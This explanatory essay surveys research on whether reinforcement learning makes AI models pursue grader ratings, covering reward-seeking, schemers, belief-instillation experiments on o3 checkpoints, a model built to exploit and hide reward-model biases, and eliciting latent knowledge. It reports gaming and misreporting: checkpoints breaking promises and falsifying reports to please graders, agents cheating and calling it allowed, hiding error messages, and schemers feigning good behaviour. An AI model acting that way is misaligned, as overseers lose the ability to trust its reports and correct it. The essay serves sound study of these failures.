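*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) compares these possibilities in one framework. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence the AI's actions. A pattern might be a simple habit, such as grabbing any rubbish in view, or a motivation, which favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. Training changes how much influence each pattern has, and patterns that cause well-rewarded behaviour tend to gain influence.

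Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, the chain of causes is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-run results

To predict whether a motive will survive, you first work out what an AI with that motive would do in training. You then trace the causal effects of those actions to see how much they would help the motive keep its influence after training. Mallen and Shlegeris call this the motive's fitness.

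A motive can be fit even if its object has no effect on training. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If its best method is to pass the tests, it will earn real reward and the motive will survive. If it can raise the number by editing the log file, without changing the reward that training uses, the edit will not reinforce the motive. A motive's fitness therefore sometimes depends on what the AI is able to do.

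Suppose an agent faces 100 coding tasks, and in 10 of them the test is faulty and accepts only incorrect code. Ignoring the reward model's score, agents with four different kinds of motive would perform as follows.

| What the AI wants | Tests passed | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 100 | Looks for whatever earns reward in its new situation |
| A distant goal, such as having as many paperclips as possible | 100 | Tries to gain long-term power |
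| A mixture of narrow things, such as making tests pass | 100 | Depends on the mixture, and may be much the same as in training |
| What the developers intended | 90 | Does what they intended |

The paperclip AI is what Mallen and Shlegeris call a *schemer*. It has no interest in coding tests, but it needs influence after training to get its paperclips, so it earns as much reward as it can. The reward-seeker passes the same tests to get reward. The third AI may have no overall goal. It could want tests to pass when it sees tests and want to please the reward model when it writes explanations. Together, these motives would cover everything training rewards.

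All three do equally well, so we can't tell from high reward which of them we have. In this model, the gap between 90 and 100 represents premises (b), (c) and (d). These premises explain why the intended motive is at a disadvantage, but schemers and mixtures have the same advantage over it as systems that pursue ratings.

Training might still produce the intended motive, because developers don't train models until they earn the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without using some tricks that would have raised their scores, because the models never tried them. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining, which includes much human behaviour to imitate. Developers can also make the intended motive prominent by describing it in training documents. And a few bad habits could make up the missing points. An AI that generally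 does what its developers intend, but has learned to satisfy faulty tests, also passes all 100. It would be a nuisance to its users, but probably much less dangerous than a schemer.

Other considerations favour different motives. A single general motive such as reward-seeking may take fewer parameters to represent than a separate motive for every situation. Narrow habits are faster to use, because the AI doesn't have to work out what would be rewarded. There are far more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer that only seeks reward in training might lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the prediction to Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence and these considerations as the prior. Nobody has measured the prior, so the comparison is more useful for organising the disagreement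 than for resolving it.

Companies also test their AIs before release and change the training if they dislike the results. In one such test, developers might credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A strict reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train this tendency out of it, whereas an AI that cared about keeping its influence would refuse. Once we take such tests into account, strict reward-seekers no longer have the highest fitness. Mallen has since added that the model leaves out how reflecting on its own motives affects an AI, which he thinks might matter more than anything in the model.

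### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

An AI with a separate, narrow motive for each kind of task does well only on familiar kinds. On a new kind it has no suitable habit, but it may still be able to work out what the grader will reward, and training would then strengthen that reasoning. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common as developers do more reinforcement learning, for the related reason that keeping track of the grader reliably earns high reward under almost any reward function. Turner allowed for a similar possibility in 2022, writing that if an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might reinforce its thoughts about reward, while each task would reinforce only its own specialised skills.

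*Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. If initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

An even simpler model shows where such a line can come from. Let there be *N* equally common kinds of task. On each task the AI can fumble, which earns nothing, or use a habit that works only for that kind of task, or reason about what the grader wants, which works for every kind. The habit and the reasoning both earn full reward. Policy gradient strengthens each option in proportion to how often the AI uses it and how far its reward exceeds the average. A habit gets this boost only on its own kind of task, which is 1/*N* of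 the total, while reasoning about the grader gets it on all of them. The reasoning therefore gains on the habits if:

initial frequency of the reasoning ÷ initial frequency of the habit > 1/N

With 10 kinds of task, reasoning about the grader has to start out more than a tenth as common as the habits, but with 1,000 kinds, a little over a thousandth is enough. The total amount of training is the same in both cases, so each habit gets a smaller share of it when there are more kinds of task.

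Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a much more general framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The aim is to replace the mostly verbal arguments used so far. The paper also tests the framework on real training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

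Another general strategy is trying to do what the user asked. This also works for mazes, sonnets and computer programs, so varied training should help it displace narrow habits too. In the simple model, variety favours neither general strategy over the other. Which one becomes dominant depends on how often the ratings reward something the user didn't want, and on how common each strategy was when reinforcement learning began. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes this competition in terms of motives and the behaviour they produce. When an action earns a high reward, the AI becomes more skilled at it and more inclined to act on the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives it could have acted on in that context. Both effects then spread to other tasks, depending on how similar they are.

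So the argument for claim 3 is stronger for a language model trained on many kinds of task with flawed graders than it was for Turner's robot, but it shows only which way training pushes, not how often training produces a system that pursues ratings. Results so far differ between models. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

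## Experiments on whether trained models pursue what the grader rewards

An AI that aims at happiness and an AI that aims at ratings produce the same scenes whenever the grader is right, so we can't tell them apart by observing those cases. Cases where the grader is wrong provide limited evidence, because an AI with a habit of adding staged smiles would also get the higher rating without aiming at ratings. A better test is to change only what an AI believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

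The easiest way to do this is to put the information in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test of this kind on a version of OpenAI's o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also included what looked like stray metadata from a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

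However, a capable model may recognise that such information was planted to test it. In some trials, models ignored the stated grader and did what users or developers wanted, because they expected the people running the test to reward that. A model that aimed only for a high rating would then look loyal to its users.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the belief through training. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader rewards a particular style of code. They then trained the model they were testing to predict the text of these documents, much as it had learned from internet text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show how an AI responds, because the model might otherwise imitate that AI.

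Most of the experiments use style choices where neither option is better. One choice is whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The others are between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors.

An early version of the experiment failed because of belief transfer. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote list comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the experiment couldn't show whom the model was trying to please.

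In the final version, the documents give the grader and a rival opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and the developers want loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Let *f* be the use of comprehensions, *G* the grader and *D* the developers:

grader gap = rate of *f* (when *G* wants *f* and *D* doesn't) − rate of *f* (when *D* wants *f* and *G* doesn't)

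Suppose the model uses comprehensions on 80% of tasks when it believes the grader rewards them, and on 30% when it believes the developers prefer them. The gap in favour of the grader is then 50 percentage points. Belief transfer is no longer a problem, because a model that followed the developers' preferences would do the opposite of what the grader rewards and have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it roughly cancels out, as does any tendency to use a style merely because the documents mentioned it.

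A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model might give both parties equal weight, give neither any weight, or fail to recall the documents while writing code.

When Højmark and colleagues average over several styles, they measure the gap in log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A nine-point rise from 50% to 59% is 0.36 in log-odds, while one from 90% to 99% is 2.4.

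### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They came from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. The alternatives to the grader were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law. The law served as a control because the researchers expected it to have little influence on a model writing code.

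The grader's lead over each of its three rivals grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues put the probability that it had grown at 100.0% in each case. The gaps between pairs of rivals, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

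Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding job and can get access only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table shows how often the model broke this promise for each set of beliefs the documents had instilled.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
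|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it had read any of these documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise almost always, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, gave similar results.

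In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that the grader ran tests that would fail if the model gave up, and made a promise it planned to break.

Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints are better at using the documents. All the checkpoints recalled the documents accurately when asked directly, but the latest one referred to them more often while working on tasks, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference. The average gap still appeared to grow against every rival, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this check relies on few answers. On ten of the task sets, it kept at most 1.1% of the earliest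 checkpoint's answers, and on some it kept none.

Later checkpoints might also find it more believable that a grader cares about quotation marks than that a company's leaders do. When the researchers asked the models to rate how realistic the documents were, a late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings than an early one, but the drop was about the same for every party. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model's rating of a document may not match how much the document affected it.

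### Checks on models with known loyalties

To test whether the gap measures loyalty, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, for instance, the version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users.

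On three of the four task sets, the users' version still slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this mostly to how they trained it, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version learned its intended preference less reliably than the other versions did. That is plausible, because the training did shift it towards users on all four task sets. But an unnoticed difference between the documents about graders and those about users could also have tilted the results towards the grader. A positive gap is therefore weaker evidence than a change in the gap during o3's training, because the researchers used the same documents for every checkpoint and any such bias should have affected them all.

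Højmark and colleagues also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce models that cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently reported that its gpt-oss model took up reward-seeking faster than its Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly.

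These figures cover one style choice on one set of tasks. Averages over all three styles also rose on most of the other task sets. The main exception was Kimi on the promise-breaking task, where it almost never used one of the styles. All the documents were about OpenAI, whose leadership has no obvious authority over a Moonshot model like Kimi.

The documents didn't mention the tricks that Redwood's models had learned, and a habit of editing tests wouldn't explain a change in how a model builds a list. So learning to cheat seems to have made these models more attentive to graders in general. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning on flawed tests can teach more than narrow bad habits.

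### How far the result goes

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from one run of one model family. vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no such growth, but this result is hard to interpret because the method is difficult to get working. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't suit it.

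The method also relies on instilling beliefs by training the model on documents. This produces a new model, and the researchers have to assume that it differs from the original only in what it believes about graders and their rivals. They did not compare the two models broadly on unrelated tasks. The method may stop working as models get better at noticing that someone has altered their beliefs.

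The tests were mostly short programming tasks. None required the model to pursue a rating over a long period or invent a powerful new way of getting one, which is what claim 2 is about. These checkpoints had not been through safety training, and o3's users did not get them.

The gap also doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. A hidden long-term aim is still possible even though o3 is open about gaming its grader. A schemer would usually avoid such obvious misbehaviour, but this version had not yet been trained to look well behaved, and a schemer might reasonably expect that nobody would retrain it thoroughly because of one broken promise in a toy task.

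### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately built a model that pursued high reward-model scores and hid that it was doing so, then challenged teams of auditors to discover its objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model built from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

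They first trained Llama on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Next, they generated several answers to each of many questions, some with instructions to maximise the reward model's score, and counted how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers, one exploiting more biases than the other, to make the model more likely to exploit biases. They held out five biases by removing the examples in which these seemed to apply. Finally, they trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

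After DPO, the model exploited the held-out biases more often too. Learning a separate habit for each rewarded bias would not explain this, because the model had only read about the held-out biases and had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate only the high-scoring answers, it exploited the rewarded biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their filter missed some answers where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, so the model learned not to exploit it. DPO would be less affected because it learns from the difference between two answers, neither of which would have exploited the held-out bias.

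Even the DPO result has another possible explanation. The held-out biases came from the same collection of documents as the rewarded ones, so the model may have learned to act out what those documents described rather than to do what reward models like. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers gave the model a set of news articles, one of which revealed a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model followed preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more than those attributed to others, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For the earlier model, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general aim of pleasing reward models is therefore fairly good for Haiku but weak for Llama.

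Sheshadri and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the Llama network that appeared both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests a shared mechanism, although the pattern also appears in response to unrelated technical text, such as chemistry.

These models show that training can connect a model's behaviour to a general idea of what reward models score highly. But the researchers supplied that idea in the documents, used explicit instructions to produce many of the examples, and rewarded the model for exploiting biases. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

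### Reward tampering and Turner's prediction

Turner's main evidence on the other side comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was clearly broken. He argues that we should expect this result if training with rewards doesn't make models care about the reward itself.

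This is good evidence that those models did not put reward above everything else, since a model that did would have had little reason to leave the function alone. It is weaker evidence about milder forms of reward-seeking. A model that cares about its rating might not think of tampering, might expect to get caught, or might find it easier to earn the rating by doing the task. Turner notes that the study tested only tampering, and that there were no experimental data on models that choose actions to maximise reward without tampering. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues begins to provide such data.

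Turner has also published criteria for deciding whether he is wrong. He predicts that no peer-reviewed paper, technical report from a major laboratory or credible replication will demonstrate a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets all three of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers a higher reward without completing the task to completing the task without a higher reward. It does this more than 70% of the time across a variety of tasks.
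- This behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task is not enough.

He makes a separate prediction about whether such behaviour could arise from reinforcement learning alone. To refute that prediction, researchers would also need evidence that the model wasn't just imitating what it had read about AIs, such as the same result from a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

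The o3 result does not meet these criteria. The training run probably counts as standard reinforcement learning, as the second condition requires. But the late checkpoint broke its promise to finish the job, so the 87% figure doesn't measure a preference for reward over completing the task. The tests of coding style don't measure this either, because the model could do the task properly whichever style it chose. The request for an odd number comes closer, because the model gave a wrong answer to please the grader, but that is one hand-picked transcript. None of these results depended on the model interfering with the process that assigned its reward.

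Turner's prediction could hold even if claim 3 were largely true. He counts choosing actions because they maximise reward as a kind of reward optimisation, but a system that did this constantly would not meet his third condition unless it also tried to influence the reward signal. The o3 result does not contradict his prediction, and it gives claim 3 some support because the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed about its grader, although nobody had set out to train it to do so.

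### Cheating rates and talk of graders

Developers and independent testers publish figures for how often models cheat, but these figures do not measure reward-seeking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

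Those are large differences in behaviour, but they could have several causes. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent might have been trying to satisfy a grader, but it might also have been careless or have learned a habit of deleting the biggest file.

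A low rate is ambiguous too, because a strongly reward-seeking model can behave very well on a cheating test if it expects to lose marks for cheating. A tester who saw the late o3 checkpoint break its promise only 9% of the time would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a warning about what such a model might do when more is at stake. Whether the warning is right depends partly on why the model cheats. A habit of skipping difficult tests may have no equivalent in a more serious setting, but a general tendency to do whatever earns a good rating could carry over. Judging by Redwood's models, the two can develop together, so a high cheating rate is a reason to look for reward-seeking, though not proof of it.

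Asking models about their motives doesn't resolve this either. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during its tests. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said it was allowed. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from these tests, including 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. If some of those runs were misunderstandings, even an accurate count of rule-breaking would overstate how often the models knowingly cheated.

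Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it mentions graders. This reasoning is informative but unreliable, because a model may think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards, or act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues tested two of the o3 checkpoints for reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without openly reasoning about the grader.

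Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is stronger evidence than awareness alone because it shows that the representation influenced what the model did. But Anthropic found that the effects were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and it saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

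## When labelled examples could teach the intended concept

A model that doesn't take its grader into account could still learn the wrong concept from the grader's labels. For labelled scenes to teach a model what happiness is, the model must be able to represent happiness, and something must lead it to learn that concept rather than another that fits the labels equally well or better.

### A concept that exists before the labels

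Wentworth expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness without any labels. He gave his reasons in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which starts with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything these people do, including whatever depends on their happiness. But you would need a very complicated rule to tell from the molecules who was happy, so predicting people does not guarantee a usable concept of happiness.

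Real neural networks seem to do better than the simulation. Networks trained for prediction often represent a tree very simply, for instance through the activity of a single neuron, and this happens across many network designs and datasets. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing is relevant far away. The exact position of a molecule in a tree has no detectable effect a mile away, because noise drowns it out. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it predicts better if it uses the summary.

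Human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution left them a jumble, since trees are a jumble too and "tree" is a natural abstraction. Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple way. He has since become more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but remains less sure about human values as a whole. The narrower claim is enough for the running example, because happiness is one of the things people care about.

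If a network already has a concept of what people want, the labels only have to pick it out. A learner that can use the network's concepts could predict most labels well with this one, which would then serve as "a proxy for our proxy of human values". The labels must be good enough to single out the concept, but not so good that the learner can work out how people produce them. Wentworth warned that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of working if the network does have a simple representation of human values, and about 10% overall. He also worried that developers would try various training objectives and keep whichever AI seemed to work, which could select for an AI that only looks good.

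Pretraining can lower both ends of the window. A model that already has a concept of happiness needs fewer labels to rule out cruder rules, such as "people are showing their teeth". But it has probably also learned about staged smiles, so it may need fewer bits to describe the raters' mistake. In the earlier example with one wrong label in a hundred, that description took 25 bits, and the intended concept gave the shorter overall description up to about 300 scenes. If the model needs only 10 bits to describe the mistake, that limit falls to about 120.

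### Whether a trillion examples would be enough

Tyre hoped that a large number of examples would make up for the vagueness of the concept. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre compares the task to bounding a volume in the space of possible values rather than hitting a point. The AI's concept could differ from Tyre's as long as the differences didn't matter. For example, Tyre wouldn't mind if the AI decided that happy people could just as well be computer emulations, but would be horrified if it created beings that went through the motions of having fun without experiencing anything. Tyre thought a trillion labelled examples might settle every question that did matter.

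Whether they do depends more on the variety of the examples than on their number. Suppose a learner scores scenes like this:

score = a × signs of enjoyment + c × consciousness + k

Everyone in the training scenes is conscious, so consciousness is always 1. Raising the weight c by 1 and lowering the constant k by 1 therefore leaves every score unchanged, so the labels can't determine c, however many scenes there are. Tyre's near misses, such as going camping and hating it, help because they vary something that matters. To determine c in the same way, developers would have to include descriptions of beings that aren't conscious, so they would need to anticipate the problem. Otherwise they would have to rely on the learner's tendency to generalise correctly.

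Wentworth raised a different objection, that some words cover several separate clusters of things and the speaker hasn't decided which one they mean. An AI that approximately learned a concept with fuzzy edges but a clear centre would probably be close enough. But if Alice asks for a "flurgle", and thinks this might be a chair, a petunia or a volcano, Bob can't be sure of satisfying her by bringing a petunia. "Happiness" may be such a word. Wentworth recalls from a psychology textbook that people's enjoyment of an activity doesn't closely match their later memory of it, and that they answer differently when asked about enjoyment and about long-term satisfaction.

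Tyre replied that the different kinds of happiness at least overlap, and that training on so many labels is more like playing a million rounds of twenty questions than hearing a single unfamiliar word. This is a good answer if the graders agree on what they are rating. But a grader who thinks about satisfaction could label a photograph of an exhausted marathon runner "happy", while one who thinks about enjoyment could label it "unhappy". If the developers don't say which they want, the AI will learn whatever mixture the graders use.

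### Raters who know everything

Suppose the graders always knew exactly how happy everyone was. The quarrelling couple would get a 3, and a model could no longer gain anything in training by predicting mistakes. Tyre asked whether this would solve the problem. Wentworth thought it might, although the AI could still end up wanting good ratings instead of happy people. Tyre then wondered how the two could ever differ if the raters knew everything. They don't differ in training, but they can afterwards:

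| Situation | Are the people happy? | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| A picnic, in training | Yes | Happy |
| A funeral, in training | No | Unhappy |
| A picnic that nobody rates, after training | Yes | None |
| A funeral, after someone has altered the database | No | Happy |

All-knowing raters would know if someone had altered the database, but the record would stay altered. The developers could add a training scene in which somebody forges ratings, and the raters would correctly mark it "unhappy". But that mark would go into a real database that was working properly. Every training example's label is its recorded rating, whatever the example is about, so no example can be evidence against the theory that the recorded rating is what matters.

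Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes a similar point about training an AI to answer questions truthfully. If the answers people supply contain no mistakes, telling the truth and telling people what they believe fit those answers equally well, so something other than the labels has to determine which one the AI learns.

Tyre also suggested a weaker requirement, that the raters know everything the AI knows. Wentworth said this might be enough to make the ratings safe, but other problems would remain. Raters who could read all of an AI's thoughts still couldn't object to a side effect it had never thought about, and training might favour AIs that didn't think about the side effects people dislike. He added that developers with this much access to an AI's thoughts would do better to set its target directly than to train it on ratings.

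### Correcting for what graders cannot see

Real graders make mistakes partly because they see only some of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what reinforcement learning from human feedback does then. The paper assumes that graders form beliefs about what they can't see and tend to prefer whichever outcome they expect to be better.

In one of their examples, an AI has to install two pieces of software, and the graders see only a log. A successful first installation adds 1 point and an error message during the second subtracts 5, so graders who see both value the result at −4. If the AI uses a command that hides error messages, the second installation still fails, but the log shows no error. Graders who assume that the AI never attempted the second installation will value the result at 1. Training then favours hiding errors, unless the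 graders are suspicious enough of a log that has no record of the second installation.

Lang and colleagues proved that this is one of two ways in which such training goes wrong. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs the average value that graders would assign from what they see. Then

J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

With unlimited comparisons, and assuming that what happens fully determines what the graders see, the training favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Suppose this policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy. By the equation, graders must then overestimate the trained policy more than the best one, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate it less, which they call *overjustification*, or both. Deceptive inflation doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive.

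Overjustification means giving up real value to make a better impression. A student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week. In an example from Lang and colleagues, software installs silently when all goes well. Graders who distrust silence will reward an AI for producing a long log, even though they would prefer not to read it. So making graders more suspicious can prevent hidden errors but encourage this kind of waste.

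If developers know what the graders believe, they can account for those beliefs when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated graders in four versions of the software examples. Standard training found the best policy in none of them. Training that used the graders' beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

The method can fail even with a perfect model of the graders' beliefs. A successful installation looks the same to graders whether or not the AI switched off error messages, so their ratings reflect only an average of the values of the two cases. If graders consider both equally likely and value the result at 4, the two cases could be worth 4 each, or 8 with the messages off and 0 with them on. Someone who inferred the second pair of values would train the AI to hide errors. Lang and colleagues proved exactly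 how much the ratings leave undetermined. When the ratings determine everything important, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Graders can't realistically have beliefs about every detail of what an AI did, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think in terms of a few features and add up the values of those they believe are present. In the running example, suppose graders give 7 points for a couple smiling together and subtract 4 for a quarrel. They miss the quarrel behind the smiles in the first photograph and give it a 7. They give a 3 to a second photograph, in which a couple is smiling but obviously quarrelling. The developers can infer from the two ratings that a quarrel lowers a rating by 4 points. If they also know that the graders missed the quarrel in the first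 photograph, they can work out that this photograph should have received a 3.

If the graders never noticed a quarrel in any photograph, the value of a quarrel could be anything, even positive. Lang and Forré give a similar example with code that contains a security flaw. When reviewers overlook the flaw, their ratings are compatible with a reward for security flaws. Adding one piece of code in which they do notice a flaw determines the value of security flaws, even though they still overlook the one in the first piece. More generally, Lang and Forré proved that the true objective can be recovered if the true features of every possible outcome can be obtained by adding and subtracting, in suitable proportions, the feature combinations that graders believe they have seen.

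The developers don't need to know the exact features that people use. A richer set of features works if it can express the same values and beliefs. However, a richer set has more unknowns, and the ratings must still determine the answer. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the richer set. To model the graders' beliefs, they suggest prompting the AI to think about its input "like a typical human evaluator". They describe this part as speculative and did not test it. An AI that imitates a grader's mistaken answer may still represent the truth internally, in which case its representations would not match the grader's beliefs.

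### Direct translators and human simulators

A capable model may already represent facts its graders can't see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such facts. In their main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after various sequences of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The chosen actions might protect the diamond, or they might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the AI has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

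The developers therefore add a second component, the *reporter*, which has access to these calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The **direct translator** finds the relevant facts in the AI's own picture of the situation and puts them into human terms.
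- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

For the photograph of the quarrelling couple, the direct translator would answer "unhappy" if the AI had other information about the quarrel, but the human simulator would still answer "happy".

If the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. If they label every case correctly, both reporters get a perfect score, even if the people don't know everything. But the two reporters will disagree as soon as the AI finds a form of tampering that people can't detect.

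Training might produce the direct translator if it is simpler than the simulator, but how simple it is depends on the AI's concepts. If the AI has a single representation of whether the couple are happy, the translator only has to look it up, though the translation could be long if the AI represents the world in some unfamiliar way. The simulator needs a model of how people reason, which sounds complicated, but a language model has already learned a lot about that. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of favouring the translator and found a possible counterexample to each. They rejected a method if they could describe any plausible case in which it would fail, so their results don't show that training would usually produce a simulator.

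After publishing *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This is difficult because a reporter might also change its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

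### Tests in which the labels fit two concepts

An agent can learn the wrong goal when two goals fit the training data equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had always been correct, so the agent had not learned this behaviour from a grader's mistakes. "Move right" fitted every training level and seems to have been easier to learn than "get the coin".

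Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on location until they spread the target over quite a large area. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the task and on what the agent learns easily.

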